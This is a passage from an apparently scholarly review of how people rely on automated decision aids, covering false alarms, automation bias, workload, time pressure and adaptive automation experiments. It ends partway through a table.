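People tend to adjust their criteria too little in response to prevalence and payoffs. Meyer and Kuchar found this pattern, known as "sluggish beta", in many experiments going back to the 1960s. People still miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. An aid might reduce this effect by raising sensitivity. In *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett tested an aid on a speeded judgment task with both common and rare targets. The aid improved participants' sensitivity but slowed them down, so they worked less efficiently than without it.

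An aid's false alarms can also lead directly to commission errors. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, 19 participants made more false alarms when the software had wrongly marked something than when it had marked nothing.

### Ignored alarms and distrusted silence

In signal detection terms, compliance is how far an alarm lowers the operator's criterion, and reliance on silence is how far silence raises it. In the worked example, both should be 1.10. In theory, compliance should depend only on how often alarms are right, and reliance on silence only on how often silence is right. Operators should therefore comply less with an aid that gives many false alarms, and rely less on the silence of an aid that misses many signals.

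Each false alarm interrupts the operator and makes her check something that turns out to be harmless. She learns that most alarms are false, so she responds later, demands more evidence before acting or stops responding altogether. This "cry wolf" effect can be reasonable, since an operator whose alarms are right 8.3% of the time should not treat each one as a real target, but it also delays or prevents action when the target is real.

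By contrast, an operator who knows that the aid misses problems has to keep checking the gauges or images even when the aid is silent. This helps her catch the problems it misses but takes attention from her other work.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether these two effects are separate. They had 32 students keep a drifting marker on target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read and needed mental arithmetic. The gauge left its safe range 40 times in 80 trials of 30 seconds each. One group had no aid, and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid announced every failure but also gave 32 false alarms. A fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students with imperfect aids knew which kind of error to expect.

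The students with the miss-prone aid caught 95% of the failures that it missed. They also answered its few alarms in 0.37 seconds on average, as fast as the students with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds), so the misses did not harm compliance. Students with the aid that gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to answer a correct alarm. They also tracked the marker worse than the perfect-aid group when their aid was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge, even though this aid never missed a failure. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance on silence, although only misses should have affected reliance.

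False alarms also hurt overall detection more than misses did. Sensitivity was 3.03 without an aid, 2.61 with the miss-prone aid and 2.04 with the false-alarm-prone aid, and only the last was reliably worse than no aid. But each group had only about eight students, and both imperfect aids made far more errors than would be acceptable in a real workplace. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier eye-tracking study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, found that frequent false alarms drew people's eyes toward the gauges and away from other tasks.

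One explanation for the wider effect is that operators notice false alarms more easily than misses, which they may never discover, so false alarms may damage trust in everything the aid does. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested this by making both errors equally visible. They had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. Before each aided image, a red light indicated that the digit was there or a green light indicated that it was not. After every answer, the students learned whether they had been right.

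The asymmetry remained. Students complied with the red light about equally whether the green light was right 75% or 95% of the time. But they relied on a green light that was right 90% of the time when the red light was right 95% of the time, and not when the red light was right only 75% of the time. The simple visibility explanation therefore fails. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, and so stop relying on the absence of an alarm as soon as they lose trust in the aid for any reason. The later journal version, *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning*, found the same asymmetry in criteria and response times but not in students' own estimates.

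The claim that false alarms do more harm overall than misses is less certain. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a Flinders University thesis, used a simulated baggage task with a 95%-reliable aid and found no evidence that false alarms harmed performance more. Perhaps false alarms cause general distrust only when they are frequent, as they were in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues.

### How far people fall short of the best combination

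Researchers can compare real operators with the benchmark by measuring how well the operators do alone and then with an aid of known accuracy. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports three such experiments. It analyzed data from 108 participants who judged whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. Each participant judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that gave its answer first. Participants knew the aid was right 93% of the time and received feedback after every image.

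With orange as the target, participants working alone had a hit rate of 82–83% and a false-alarm rate of 13–14%. With the aid, the rates were 89–90% and 8–10%. They would have done better by copying the aid every time (93% and 7%). The aid raised their d′ by 0.54 on average, and the best use of it would have added another 0.69. Their criterion was −0.54 when the aid answered "orange" and +0.60 when it answered "blue", about half as far from zero as the best values of −1.19 and +1.19. In the worked example, an operator who shifts too little finds more of the targets that the aid missed than the benchmark would give, but makes more mistakes overall.

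In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a numerical rating of the strength of its evidence, but participants appeared to ignore it. A points system did not clearly help either. Bartlett and McCarley could not rule out another explanation, in which people keep their criterion unchanged and side with the aid in a fixed share of disagreements. They found this less plausible because it fitted the data equally well only if that share could range from 0 to 100% across people.

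In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 participants did a detection task with and without an aid, and they fell furthest below the benchmark when the aid was most reliable and the task hardest, which is where a good aid could help most. People also use aids inefficiently in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* and in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024), so the problem is not limited to tasks with colored dots. In the digit search by Wiczorek and colleagues, students with the less accurate aids would have reached a d′ of 1.93 in the final aided block if they had always followed the lights, but they reached 1.46, hardly more than the 1.41 they had just reached alone.

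Even perfect use of an aid has limits. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the highest sensitivity that an operator and a yes-or-no aid can reach together, and found that it is close to

d′ (together) = √(d′ₕ² + d′ₐ² − 0.3 d′ₕ d′ₐ),

where h is the human and a is the aid. If each has a d′ of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. If the aid's d′ is only 0.5, they reach 1.08, so the aid adds very little. If it is 2, they reach 2.06, and now the human adds very little. Where one is much better than the other, a small error in how much weight the operator gives the aid can make the pair worse than the better one alone. This may help explain why the aid in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* improved detection for novices but not for certified screeners.

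Showing people how confident an aid is may change how readily they accept its advice without helping them tell right advice from wrong. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose vehicles for simulated missions with advice that was right 75% of the time. For about half the students, the aid also displayed whether it was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When its confidence was lower, these students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the correct advice, and the confidence labels did not improve their overall accuracy.

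Under-reliance also appears with recent AI systems. In a question-answering game in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams with two AI advisers failed to take correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped them. When their first answer was correct, they switched to a wrong one 1.7% of the time, but this rate rose above 10% when both AIs agreed on the wrong answer. Some bias toward accepting advice can be useful. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), when the AI is more accurate than the person, this bias helps more as the person gets better at telling good advice from bad.

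These results seem to contradict the experiments on automation bias, but the tasks were different. The participants who judged dots had only one image to examine and no other tasks, and the aid was better at the task than they were. In the flight and life-support simulations, the evidence against the aid was clear, but people were busy with other tasks and often did not take it in. The same operator may give a good aid too little weight when she studies the evidence, and fail to study the evidence when she is busy. A 1974 experiment described by Meyer and Kuchar found some of both tendencies. People listening for a faint sound generally gave too little weight to a visual cue. When the cue was highly accurate, they seemed to listen less and depend on it more, although the sound was still the better evidence.

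### Cancers the software did not mark

Breast screening shows how hard it can be to tell sensible use of an aid from over-reliance. Clinicians called readers examine mammograms and decide which women to recall for further tests. Detection software marks areas that might be cancer so that readers don't overlook them. In a series of British studies in the 2000s, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues found that readers using the software did worse on cancers it had not marked than readers working without it. Earlier studies had concluded that the software either helped on average or made no difference. The British team found that it reduced errors for some readers on some cases and increased them for others.

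Some readers made such errors even though they said they distrusted the software, so complacency does not adequately explain them. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe three ways a reader could miss an unmarked cancer. She might search the image less thoroughly. She might decide to recall a woman and then, against the screening procedure, change her mind because the software had marked nothing. Or, without breaking any rule, she might require stronger evidence before recalling a woman. For example, a reader who would normally recall a woman for a slightly suspicious area might wait to see whether the software marks it, and decide against recall when it does not.

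A reader has good reasons to raise her criterion like this. A screening program can follow up only a limited number of women, so if she recalls more because of the software's marks, she has to recall fewer of the others. If the software finds most cancers, the absence of a mark is also evidence that there is no cancer. Alberdi and colleagues call this "normative reliance" because it can follow from sound reasoning, but they warn that readers may overdo it. The procedure, however, treated the marks only as prompts to look and gave readers no permission to treat an unmarked area as safer. A reader could therefore be close to the statistical benchmark while using the software in a way its designers did not intend.

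The software can also contribute to misses even when readers don't treat the absence of a mark as evidence that nothing is there. Readers felt they had to explain every mark to themselves, so numerous false marks took time and attention they needed for the rest of the image. They might also take a correct mark less seriously when it was surrounded by obviously false ones. Training readers to be less complacent would do little to solve either problem.

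The benchmark also counts only the total number of missed cancers, giving each the same weight. Alberdi and colleagues point out that an aid could reduce risk for the average patient but increase it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group, if it often misses their cancers and readers have learned from other patients' cases to trust the absence of an alarm.

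## What high workload does to reliance on an aid

High workload can increase or reduce an operator's reliance on an aid. Suppose a pump fails in a chemical plant and sets off 30 alarms in two minutes, while a repair crew waits on the radio for instructions. The control-room operator's aid names a blocked valve as the cause. Checking the readings that would confirm this takes half a minute, while accepting it takes one click, so she may well accept it unchecked. But she may also be too busy to read the diagnosis and work out what to do about it, in which case she would ignore the aid and do whatever she did the last time a pump failed.

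High workload could make people rely too much on an aid or neglect it altogether. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) cites research on both sides. In some studies, people used automation more when a task became demanding, to lighten the burden. In others, they used it less because they felt more vulnerable or less in control.

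When the aid misses a problem, both predictions imply that the operator will miss it too. An over-reliant operator assumes that no alert means no problem, and one who is too busy to notice the aid is probably too busy to search for the problem herself. The predictions differ only when the aid gives advice. The over-reliant operator follows it whether it is right or wrong, while the overloaded operator does not act on it in either case. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish over-reliance from overload by counting only missed problems.

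Researchers have also used "load" to mean several different things. One is extra tasks, which take the operator's eyes and hands away from the aid. Another is advice that takes a lot of effort to check, even for someone with nothing else to do. A third is a deadline, which can end a check before it is finished. A fourth is fatigue, which reduces the operator's capacity without changing the work. There is no reason to expect all of these to change reliance in the same way.

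### Many tasks or one hard check

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reflects the older view that operators become complacent only when they handle several tasks at once, as in the 1993 experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues. If that view were complete, an employer could prevent complacency by giving each operator a single task.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, compared this view with evidence from health care and other fields. They looked for studies from 1983 to 2015 in which people made errors while using automation, even though those people could have verified its output and done the task by hand. Of the 890 papers they found, 40 qualified, and only six of those were about health care. For each task, they noted whether people had other work to do and rated how complex it was to verify the automation's output.

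Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias in single tasks, usually ones that involved diagnosis rather than monitoring and where the aid's answer was hard to verify. A glance at a gauge shows whether an alarm about it is right, but to verify a drug warning, a physician may have to consider the patient's other medicines, allergies and test results, and then look the drug up. Lyell and Coiera concluded that the bias is linked to the cognitive load of the decision, which can come from several easy tasks or one hard check. This would also explain why people who only monitored did so well in 1993, since their checks were easy.

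The review shows an association across very different experiments, few of which tested whether people made significantly more errors with the aid than a control group did without it. Some of the errors may therefore be due to difficult evidence alone.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment by Lyell, Coiera and others, varied the load directly. In it, 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree each prescribed for nine imaginary patients. An easy case listed three medicines and had six pieces of information, while a complex one listed eight medicines and had 17. In some easy cases, a dose calculation interrupted the students while they were reading about a drug, and they had to keep three facts in mind to solve it. Every case contained one medicine that would endanger the patient.

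When the software failed to flag that medicine and flagged a safe one instead, the extra load made no reliable difference:

| Case | Missed the dangerous medicine, no software | Missed it, software silent | Left out the safe medicine that the software flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 46% | 79% | 69% |
| Easy, with interruption | 55% | 79% | 60% |
| Complex | 48% | 75% | 64% |

The software's errors clearly misled the students, but the test of workload was weak. Students without the software did almost as well on the complex cases as on the easy ones, so the added information can't have made the task much harder. Each false warning also concerned only one medicine, which students could look up in the same reference whether the case listed three medicines or eight. The interruption appeared only to students who opened the drug information, and the analysis left out cases where it never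 appeared, so the interrupted group excluded people who had looked nothing up.

Ranes and colleagues had 17 US Army aviators handle four simulated flight tasks at once in trials of about five minutes. The aviators could hand any task to automation themselves, and when their performance on a task dropped, a prompt suggested doing so. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. This fits the prediction that busy people rely on automation, but it is a correlation. The order in which the researchers raised and lowered the difficulty did not affect how much the aviators used automation.

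The aviators also used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. Overall performance improved by about one point for every additional 10% of the time the automation was on, but the aviators did not rate their workload any lower. Ranes and colleagues did not measure how many of the automation's errors the aviators caught, so the higher scores may have come with poorer checking.

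### Less time for each decision

Experiments with deadlines have produced conflicting results. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more. Their overall performance benefited when the aid was highly reliable and suffered when it was not.

*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier results by Rice and Keller in which unhurried operators often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure they followed it, and so did as well as the aid or better. In the later experiments, time pressure helped only when the targets were hard to find. This benefit is little evidence of safety when the aid fails, because operators who comply more readily will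 also accept more of its wrong answers.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey as evidence that time pressure reduces reliance on an aid. People screened X-ray images of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds each, with an aid of high reliability, one of low reliability, or none. When the advice came before the image, the shorter limit harmed performance with or without an aid. Showing the advice after people had inspected the image protected them from this harm. If hurried people who saw the advice first had relied more on the highly reliable aid, it should have offset some of the harm. The result is therefore good evidence against the increase that Rice found, but weaker evidence of a decrease.

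In the earlier luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues, novices had a sensitivity of 2.81 with ten seconds per image and 1.96 with five. The aid's sensitivity was 2.59, so the hurried novices had good reason to depend on it more, but there was no sign that they did. Rieger and colleagues suggest that Rice's deadlines were so much tighter that people had little choice but to follow the aid. Rieger's novices also did better without the aid than Rice's participants did, so they needed it less. This fits the later finding that the benefit Rice found depended on the targets being difficult. Perhaps people turn to an aid when they can't do the task in the time they have, but keep relying on their own judgment when the deadline only makes them less accurate.

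The studies may also disagree because "reliance" covers both how often people follow the aid and how carefully they check it. Rieger and Manzey (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, had people search for target letters in a simulated medical task. Participants searched less when they were hurried, and also when they had an aid. They tended to follow the aid's advice without checking it thoroughly. A highly reliable aid made up for the sensitivity they lost under time pressure, but participants with an aid always did worse than the aid alone. They searched too little to be a good safeguard against its errors, and they still overruled it too often to get its full benefit.

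In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject an aid's choice of unmanned vehicle. With less time, participants judged the advice less accurately and rated their workload higher, and showing them more of the aid's reasoning did not remove the effect. In a conference paper on how people work with AI, Salat reports that the hurried participants detected fewer of the aid's errors. This finding is more directly relevant to automation bias than overall accuracy is, and it supports the prediction that operators under time pressure check less well.

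### Pathologists against a countdown

Most of these participants were not professionals, but Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of stained tissue, a routine task that people find hard to do by eye. Two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with an AI system's estimates on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

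The AI reduced the average error in the experts' estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points when they did.

To count cases of automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumor cells, the minimum a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 AI-supported judgments (7%), an expert who had been right alone moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also lay. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone moved to the right side, in agreement with the AI. Harmful switches toward the AI outnumbered helpful ones by this measure, even though the average error shrank.

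The harmful switches were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 judgments in each condition. They seemed to be worse under time pressure, with an average error of 27.8 points against 19.4. But the errors varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 21 and 17 points, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues did not test the difference statistically.

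The evidence is firmer that the countdown made the experts give the AI more weight. Rosbach and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0, for an expert who kept the original estimate, to 1, for one who adopted the AI's. An expert who first said 20%, saw the AI say 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a small but statistically reliable increase. Giving the AI more weight may have been sensible, because the experts' own estimates were less accurate when hurried. More experienced experts gave the AI less weight, which would protect them from its errors but also deprive them of some of its good advice.

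The 7% figure is a share of all AI-supported judgments, including the many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The share must be higher among judgments where the AI was wrong and the expert had been right. But experts do not always agree with themselves. Someone who estimates 27% today might estimate 23% in two weeks without any help, and this would count as automation bias if the AI had also wrongly estimated less than 25%. The experts did not do a second round without the AI, so it is unknown how many of the 38 switches happened this way. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists usually feel pressed because they have too many cases, not because each case is timed.

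### A night without sleep

An experiment published in 2011 found that people checked an aid more when they were tired. In contrast, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians as least likely to catch an aid's errors when the aid has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and they are at the end of a shift.

Thirty-two engineering students supervised the same simulated life-support system that Manzey and colleagues used. Each student worked one session during the day and another from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Half had an aid that only diagnosed faults, and the other half had one that also carried out the repair steps once the student approved them.

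The students checked more carefully at night. They opened 97% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92% during the day, and took 22.7 seconds rather than 19.6 before ordering a repair. Near the end of the second session, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students who met it during the day followed it (44%), compared with one of the 16 who met it at night (6%). The seven had opened an average of 62% of the readings that would have exposed the error, while the nine daytime students who rejected the diagnosis had opened all of them.

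The extra care at night came with more reported effort and slower responses on the secondary task of clicking on an icon. The students seem to have known they were impaired and to have protected the main task by neglecting the secondary one. Those with the more automated aid also had more trouble at night when they had to go back to managing faults without it.

The groups were small, and one night in a laboratory differs from a week of night shifts on a hospital ward. The researchers thought checking might have helped the students stay awake, so the effect may hold only when there is little else to do. A nurse with ten patients can't make up for tiredness by spending longer on every alert. Still, the students rated their workload higher at night, when they were checking best, so high workload ratings don't reliably show that an operator has begun to over-rely on an aid.

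### Help at the busiest moment

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that ambiguous cases and time pressure may increase the need for support and the risk of over-reliance at the same time. This complicates the case for giving operators help when they are overloaded, even if that is when they need it most. The example of the inspector of metal castings shows how large both effects could be, even if she uses her software as well as possible.

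Suppose a rush of work cuts her sensitivity from 2 to 1, while the software stays 90% accurate and half the castings are still cracked. Her own evidence is now weaker, so she should give the software's answer more weight. Her best criterion after an alarm moves from −1.10 to −2.20, and her best criterion after silence moves from +1.10 to +2.20.

| | Unhurried (d′ = 2) | Hurried (d′ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
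| Mistakes per 1,000 castings without the software | 159 | 309 |
| Mistakes per 1,000 with the best use of it | 70 | 99 |
| Cracks found among those the software missed | 46% | 4% |

The software prevents about 210 of her mistakes per 1,000 castings when she is hurried and 89 when she is not, so it helps her more than twice as much in the rush. But when hurried, she finds hardly any of the cracks it misses. If she copied its answer every time, she would make 100 mistakes on those 1,000 castings, and her own inspection reduces that by only one. Although she has done nothing wrong, an employer who relies on her to catch the software's errors has almost no protection at the busiest time.

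Withholding the software would be much worse, as long as it stays accurate. However, the conditions that overload a person can also make an aid less accurate. A plant upset may produce combinations of readings that the aid's designers never tested, and *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable system may respond to unfamiliar input with a confident error that a busy clinician does not question. If the inspector's software fell to 60% accuracy during the rush and she kept using it as if it were 90% accurate, she would make about 384 mistakes per 1,000 castings, compared with 309 if she switched it off.

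An aid meant for peak workload therefore has to be accurate at peak workload, and its average accuracy over a quiet month is a poor guide to that. Where designers can't be sure of its accuracy, they can make its advice quicker to verify. The plant operator has no time to open five readings while 30 alarms are sounding, but she might have time to check one if the aid showed the flow through a valve next to its diagnosis that the valve is blocked.

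## Aids that switch on when needed compared with aids that stay on

When an aid runs all day, its operator has many quiet hours to get used to not checking it. An adaptive aid might avoid this by coming on only when she is overloaded. The rest of the time she does the whole job herself, which should keep her in practice and aware of what is happening. Designers hope this will relieve overload without the loss of checking that can come with constant help.

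But operators also lose useful advice when an aid switches off. Suppose half of the casting inspector's work comes in rushes, and she uses her 90%-accurate software as well as anyone could. If it stays on, she makes 70 mistakes per 1,000 castings in quiet periods and 99 in rushes, an average of about 85. If it comes on only in rushes, she makes 159 mistakes per 1,000 in quiet periods, which raises her average to 129. Someone who used advice perfectly would never benefit from losing it. The case for adaptive aids therefore depends on real operators using constant help badly and using help better when it is intermittent.

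### How an adaptive aid decides when to help

An adaptive aid works as a control loop, like a thermostat. The system measures something about the operator or the situation, uses the measurement to estimate how well she is coping, compares the estimate with a threshold, and switches the help on or off, then repeats the cycle. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, describe the aim as keeping the operator in a target zone, so the loop can also take help away when she has too little to do.

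An aid can also switch on in stages. De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, describe a warship system in which the computer always assesses every nearby ship and aircraft, and only its authority changes. At the lowest level, the crew can look up the computer's assessment. At the next, they get a warning when it differs from their own. At the third, the computer acts but informs the crew, who can stop it. At the highest, it acts alone.

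The simplest trigger for such a change is a critical event, like an unidentified aircraft coming within a set distance of the ship. This needs no sensors on the operator, and designers can fit it to existing procedures. But it works only for events they have foreseen, and it takes no account of how the crew are coping, so help may arrive when the crew are already dealing with the aircraft. The chosen distance also determines how much time they have to act. De Greef and Arciszewski use critical events as a safety net for single objects that the crew have missed, and estimate workload separately to decide when the crew need general relief.

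Help can also switch on when the operator's performance drops. This directs help to people who are struggling, but only after they have started making mistakes. The system also has to know the right answers. An experimenter who moves icons on a map knows which moves a participant missed, but in a real control room nobody may discover a missed change for hours. Researchers often add an artificial task and score that instead, but de Greef and Arciszewski consider this unworkable outside the laboratory.

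An aid that switches on or off based on a small sample of the operator's performance will sometimes do so at the wrong time. Suppose it comes on when the operator notices fewer than two of four changes. An operator who notices 60% of changes on average would fall below that mark about 18% of the time by chance.

A system that uses physiological signals can act before the operator makes a mistake. However, the body takes time to respond to a heavier load, and the system has to average noisy readings. The brain-signal system that Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tested in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* based each decision on the previous 20 seconds. The signals can also show strain in an operator who is doing well by trying harder. The system would then give her help she did not need to perform well, and the change of control might disrupt her work.

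Another approach is to model the operator by estimating her workload from her tasks. On a warship, the estimate might use the number of aircraft on the screen and how hard they are to identify, or it might use the ship's telemetry. Such a model can predict overload, so the aid can switch on in time. But a simple model assigns the same workload to a novice and an expert, and to the same person at 9 a.m. and 4 a.m.

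Because each trigger has weaknesses, some designers combine several. If either of two signals can switch the aid on, it will miss fewer moments of overload but come on more often when it isn't needed. Requiring both signals makes these false alarms less common, but the aid will more often come on late or not at all.

When overload is rare, even a fairly accurate trigger switches the aid on mostly when it isn't needed, just as most of the inspector's alarms were false when cracked castings were rare. If an operator is overloaded in 50 of every 1,000 minutes, a trigger that detects 80% of those minutes but also switches the aid on in 10% of the others would turn it on for 135 minutes. In 95 of them, or about 70%, she would not need the help.

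The aid can also switch on and off too quickly, partly because it lowers the operator's workload. The workload estimate then falls below the threshold, the aid goes off and her workload climbs again. With a threshold of 70, successive readings of 69, 72, 68 and 73 would change who does the task three times. Each time, the operator has to work out what the aid has done and what she now has to do. Designers can set separate thresholds, for example switching the aid on at 75 and off at 60, or require it to stay in each state for a minimum time. Both remedies reduce rapid switching, but they make the aid slower to respond, so it switches late more often.

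### A reconnaissance mission with help at the halfway point

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, compared an adaptive aid with a fixed one in a simulated army reconnaissance mission. Sixteen people aged 18 to 28 each completed 12 missions of about five minutes, doing four tasks at once. They had six seconds to identify each of 20 targets found by a drone. They restarted or rerouted a ground robot each of the seven times it stopped. They also listened for their own call sign on the radio and answered questions about the situation. An icon on a map moved eight times per mission, and they pressed the space bar whenever they noticed. In the high-load missions, only four of the 20 call signs were their own, compared with 16 in the low-load missions, so they had to listen more carefully.

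The aid was a target-recognition system that identified the drone's targets for participants. A third of the missions had no aid. In another third, it came on for everyone halfway through. In the adaptive condition, it also came on halfway through, but only for participants who had noticed fewer than two of the first four icon moves.

| Measure | No aid | Fixed aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
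| Icon moves noticed after the halfway point | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Situation questions answered correctly after the halfway point | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Time to acknowledge own call sign after the halfway point | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Workload rating for the mission (0–100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The differences between the fixed and adaptive aids were statistically reliable except on the situation questions. Participants noticed 42.9% of icon moves with the fixed aid and 57.8% with the adaptive aid, a difference of 14.9 percentage points, or 35% of the fixed aid's figure. Parasuraman and colleagues give this advantage as 54% in one place and 34% in another. The 54% may come from dividing the 14.9 points by 27.7, the average number of points the two aids added. Each participant had 16 moves to notice in the second halves of the missions in each condition, so the advantage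 was a little over two moves per person.

Parasuraman and colleagues attribute this advantage to helping people only when they need it, but the two conditions were almost identical. Under high load, every participant fell below the threshold, so everyone got the aid at the same moment as in the fixed condition. Under low load, the aid stayed off for three participants the first time they did the mission and for one the second time. Participants therefore received the same help as in the fixed condition in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions. The other four missions cannot explain the gap, because each would have had to raise detection by about 238 percentage points to produce an average gain of 14.9 points across all 64.

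The difference must therefore have another cause. It could be chance, since there were only 16 participants. The participants may also have guessed that the aid sometimes depended on how well they were doing, and tried harder. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that the adaptive aid's benefit would be greater under high load, but the differences between the conditions did not vary reliably with load. Even a greater benefit under high load would not have been evidence for better timing, because the two aids behaved identically under high load.

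In the first low-load adaptive mission, the 13 participants who got the aid caught up with the three who did not. Parasuraman and colleagues see this as a sign that adaptive help evens out performance. Some of the catching up would probably have happened without the aid, because a score based on four icon moves depends heavily on luck. People selected for low scores therefore tend to improve the next time, and those with high scores tend to do worse.

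The experiment also did not measure automation bias. It tested whether participants noticed that an icon had moved, which measures situation awareness rather than the ability to catch the aid's mistakes. Parasuraman and colleagues report no errors by the aid and give no figure for its reliability. They told participants to monitor its results, but someone who accepted every identification without checking would have had more time to watch the map and might have scored better. Even the fixed aid was off for the first half of each mission, so nobody worked with constant help. The results are good evidence that automating one of four tasks leaves people more attention for the others, but they do not show that adaptive timing is better.

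### Giving a task back to the operator

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested the detection of automation failures more directly in 1996. Their participants did much the same three tasks as in the 1993 experiment on constant and variable reliability, again with an automated system monitoring the engines. They worked for three 30-minute sessions.

In the middle of the second session, the researchers had one group do the engine task by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only the participants who had been detecting too few failures did so. In the comparison groups, the engine task stayed automated throughout. All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. Once the automation was running again, both groups that had taken the task back detected significantly more failures than before.

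This supports a form of adaptive automation that withdraws help for a while, rather than one that provides it during overload. The benefit came from the withdrawal and appeared after the help returned. An aid that responds only to overload would not necessarily have this effect. If an operator is busy all day, the aid might never switch off, and she would never get the manual practice.

The group that took over the engine task at a set time improved, as did the group in which the switch to manual control depended on each person's performance. An employer could therefore try scheduling periods of manual work without building a system to estimate workload. The obvious time would be when work is quiet, because taking a task back adds to the operator's load.

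Manual control may improve monitoring because handling malfunctions themselves reminds operators what malfunctions look like. It may also get operators back into the habit of checking the engine gauges as they scan the screen, and the habit may last for a time after the automation resumes. If the reminder is what matters, a short exercise with examples of malfunctions might work as well as ten minutes of manual control, but if the habit matters, operators would need to do the actual task alongside their other work. The experiment followed people for about 40 minutes after the manual period, so it does not show how often they would need another manual period in a working week.

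### The amount of help and its timing

An adaptive aid usually provides less help than one that stays on, so it can do worse for that reason alone. In *Comparing Types Of Adaptive Automation Within A Multi-tasking Environment* (Taylor, 2012), 60 students each operated a simulated ground robot in four 24-minute missions. They drove it along a route, looked for armed people on its video feed and reported any icons that appeared, disappeared or moved on a map. For 31 students, the aid beeped whenever the map changed, and for the other 29, it drove the robot. Each student had the aid on throughout two missions and used an adaptive version in the other two.

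Students noticed 85.9% of the map changes when the beep was always on, but only 70.0% when it was adaptive. For the students whose aid drove the robot, making the aid adaptive made no reliable difference to how many changes they noticed.

The adaptive aid's late switching explains the drop. The map task alternated between easy and hard, mostly in six-minute periods, and the aid switched three minutes after each change. Taylor chose this delay to allow for the time a real system would need to detect a change in the operator's state and confirm that it would last. As a result, the beep was on for half of the time the task was hard and half of the time it was easy, so it matched the students' needs no better than chance.

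The students who never had the beep noticed 55.0% of the changes. A student who had the beep half the time, and noticed 85.9% of changes with it and 55.0% without it, would notice about 70.5% overall. Students with the adaptive version noticed almost exactly that share. They seem to have lost the benefit of the beep whenever it was off and gained nothing from the switching.

Across both groups, students spotted slightly more of the armed people when their aid was adaptive (75% against 71%), possibly because they paid more attention to the video and less to the map. Variation in their heartbeat suggested that the adaptive beep also reduced workload, while the adaptive driving aid increased it. An adaptive aid may therefore need to help with the task that is causing the overload. The beep marked every change correctly, so the experiment measured overall performance and could not test whether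 students caught an aid's errors.

Constant help can also be a nuisance when the operator does not need it. *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) describes an experiment in which 22 students supervised a system that holds a vessel in position at sea. They watched nine readings, including wind, waves and thruster power. After a few minutes an alarm sounded, and they had to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the vessel. In half of the scenarios, they spent the last two minutes before the alarm on an unrelated task. Half of the scenarios had arrows marking the readings that had changed significantly.

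| Condition | Correct decisions | Workload rating (0–150) |
|---|---|---|
| Not interrupted, no arrows | 80% | 49.6 |
| Not interrupted, arrows | 70% | 52.7 |
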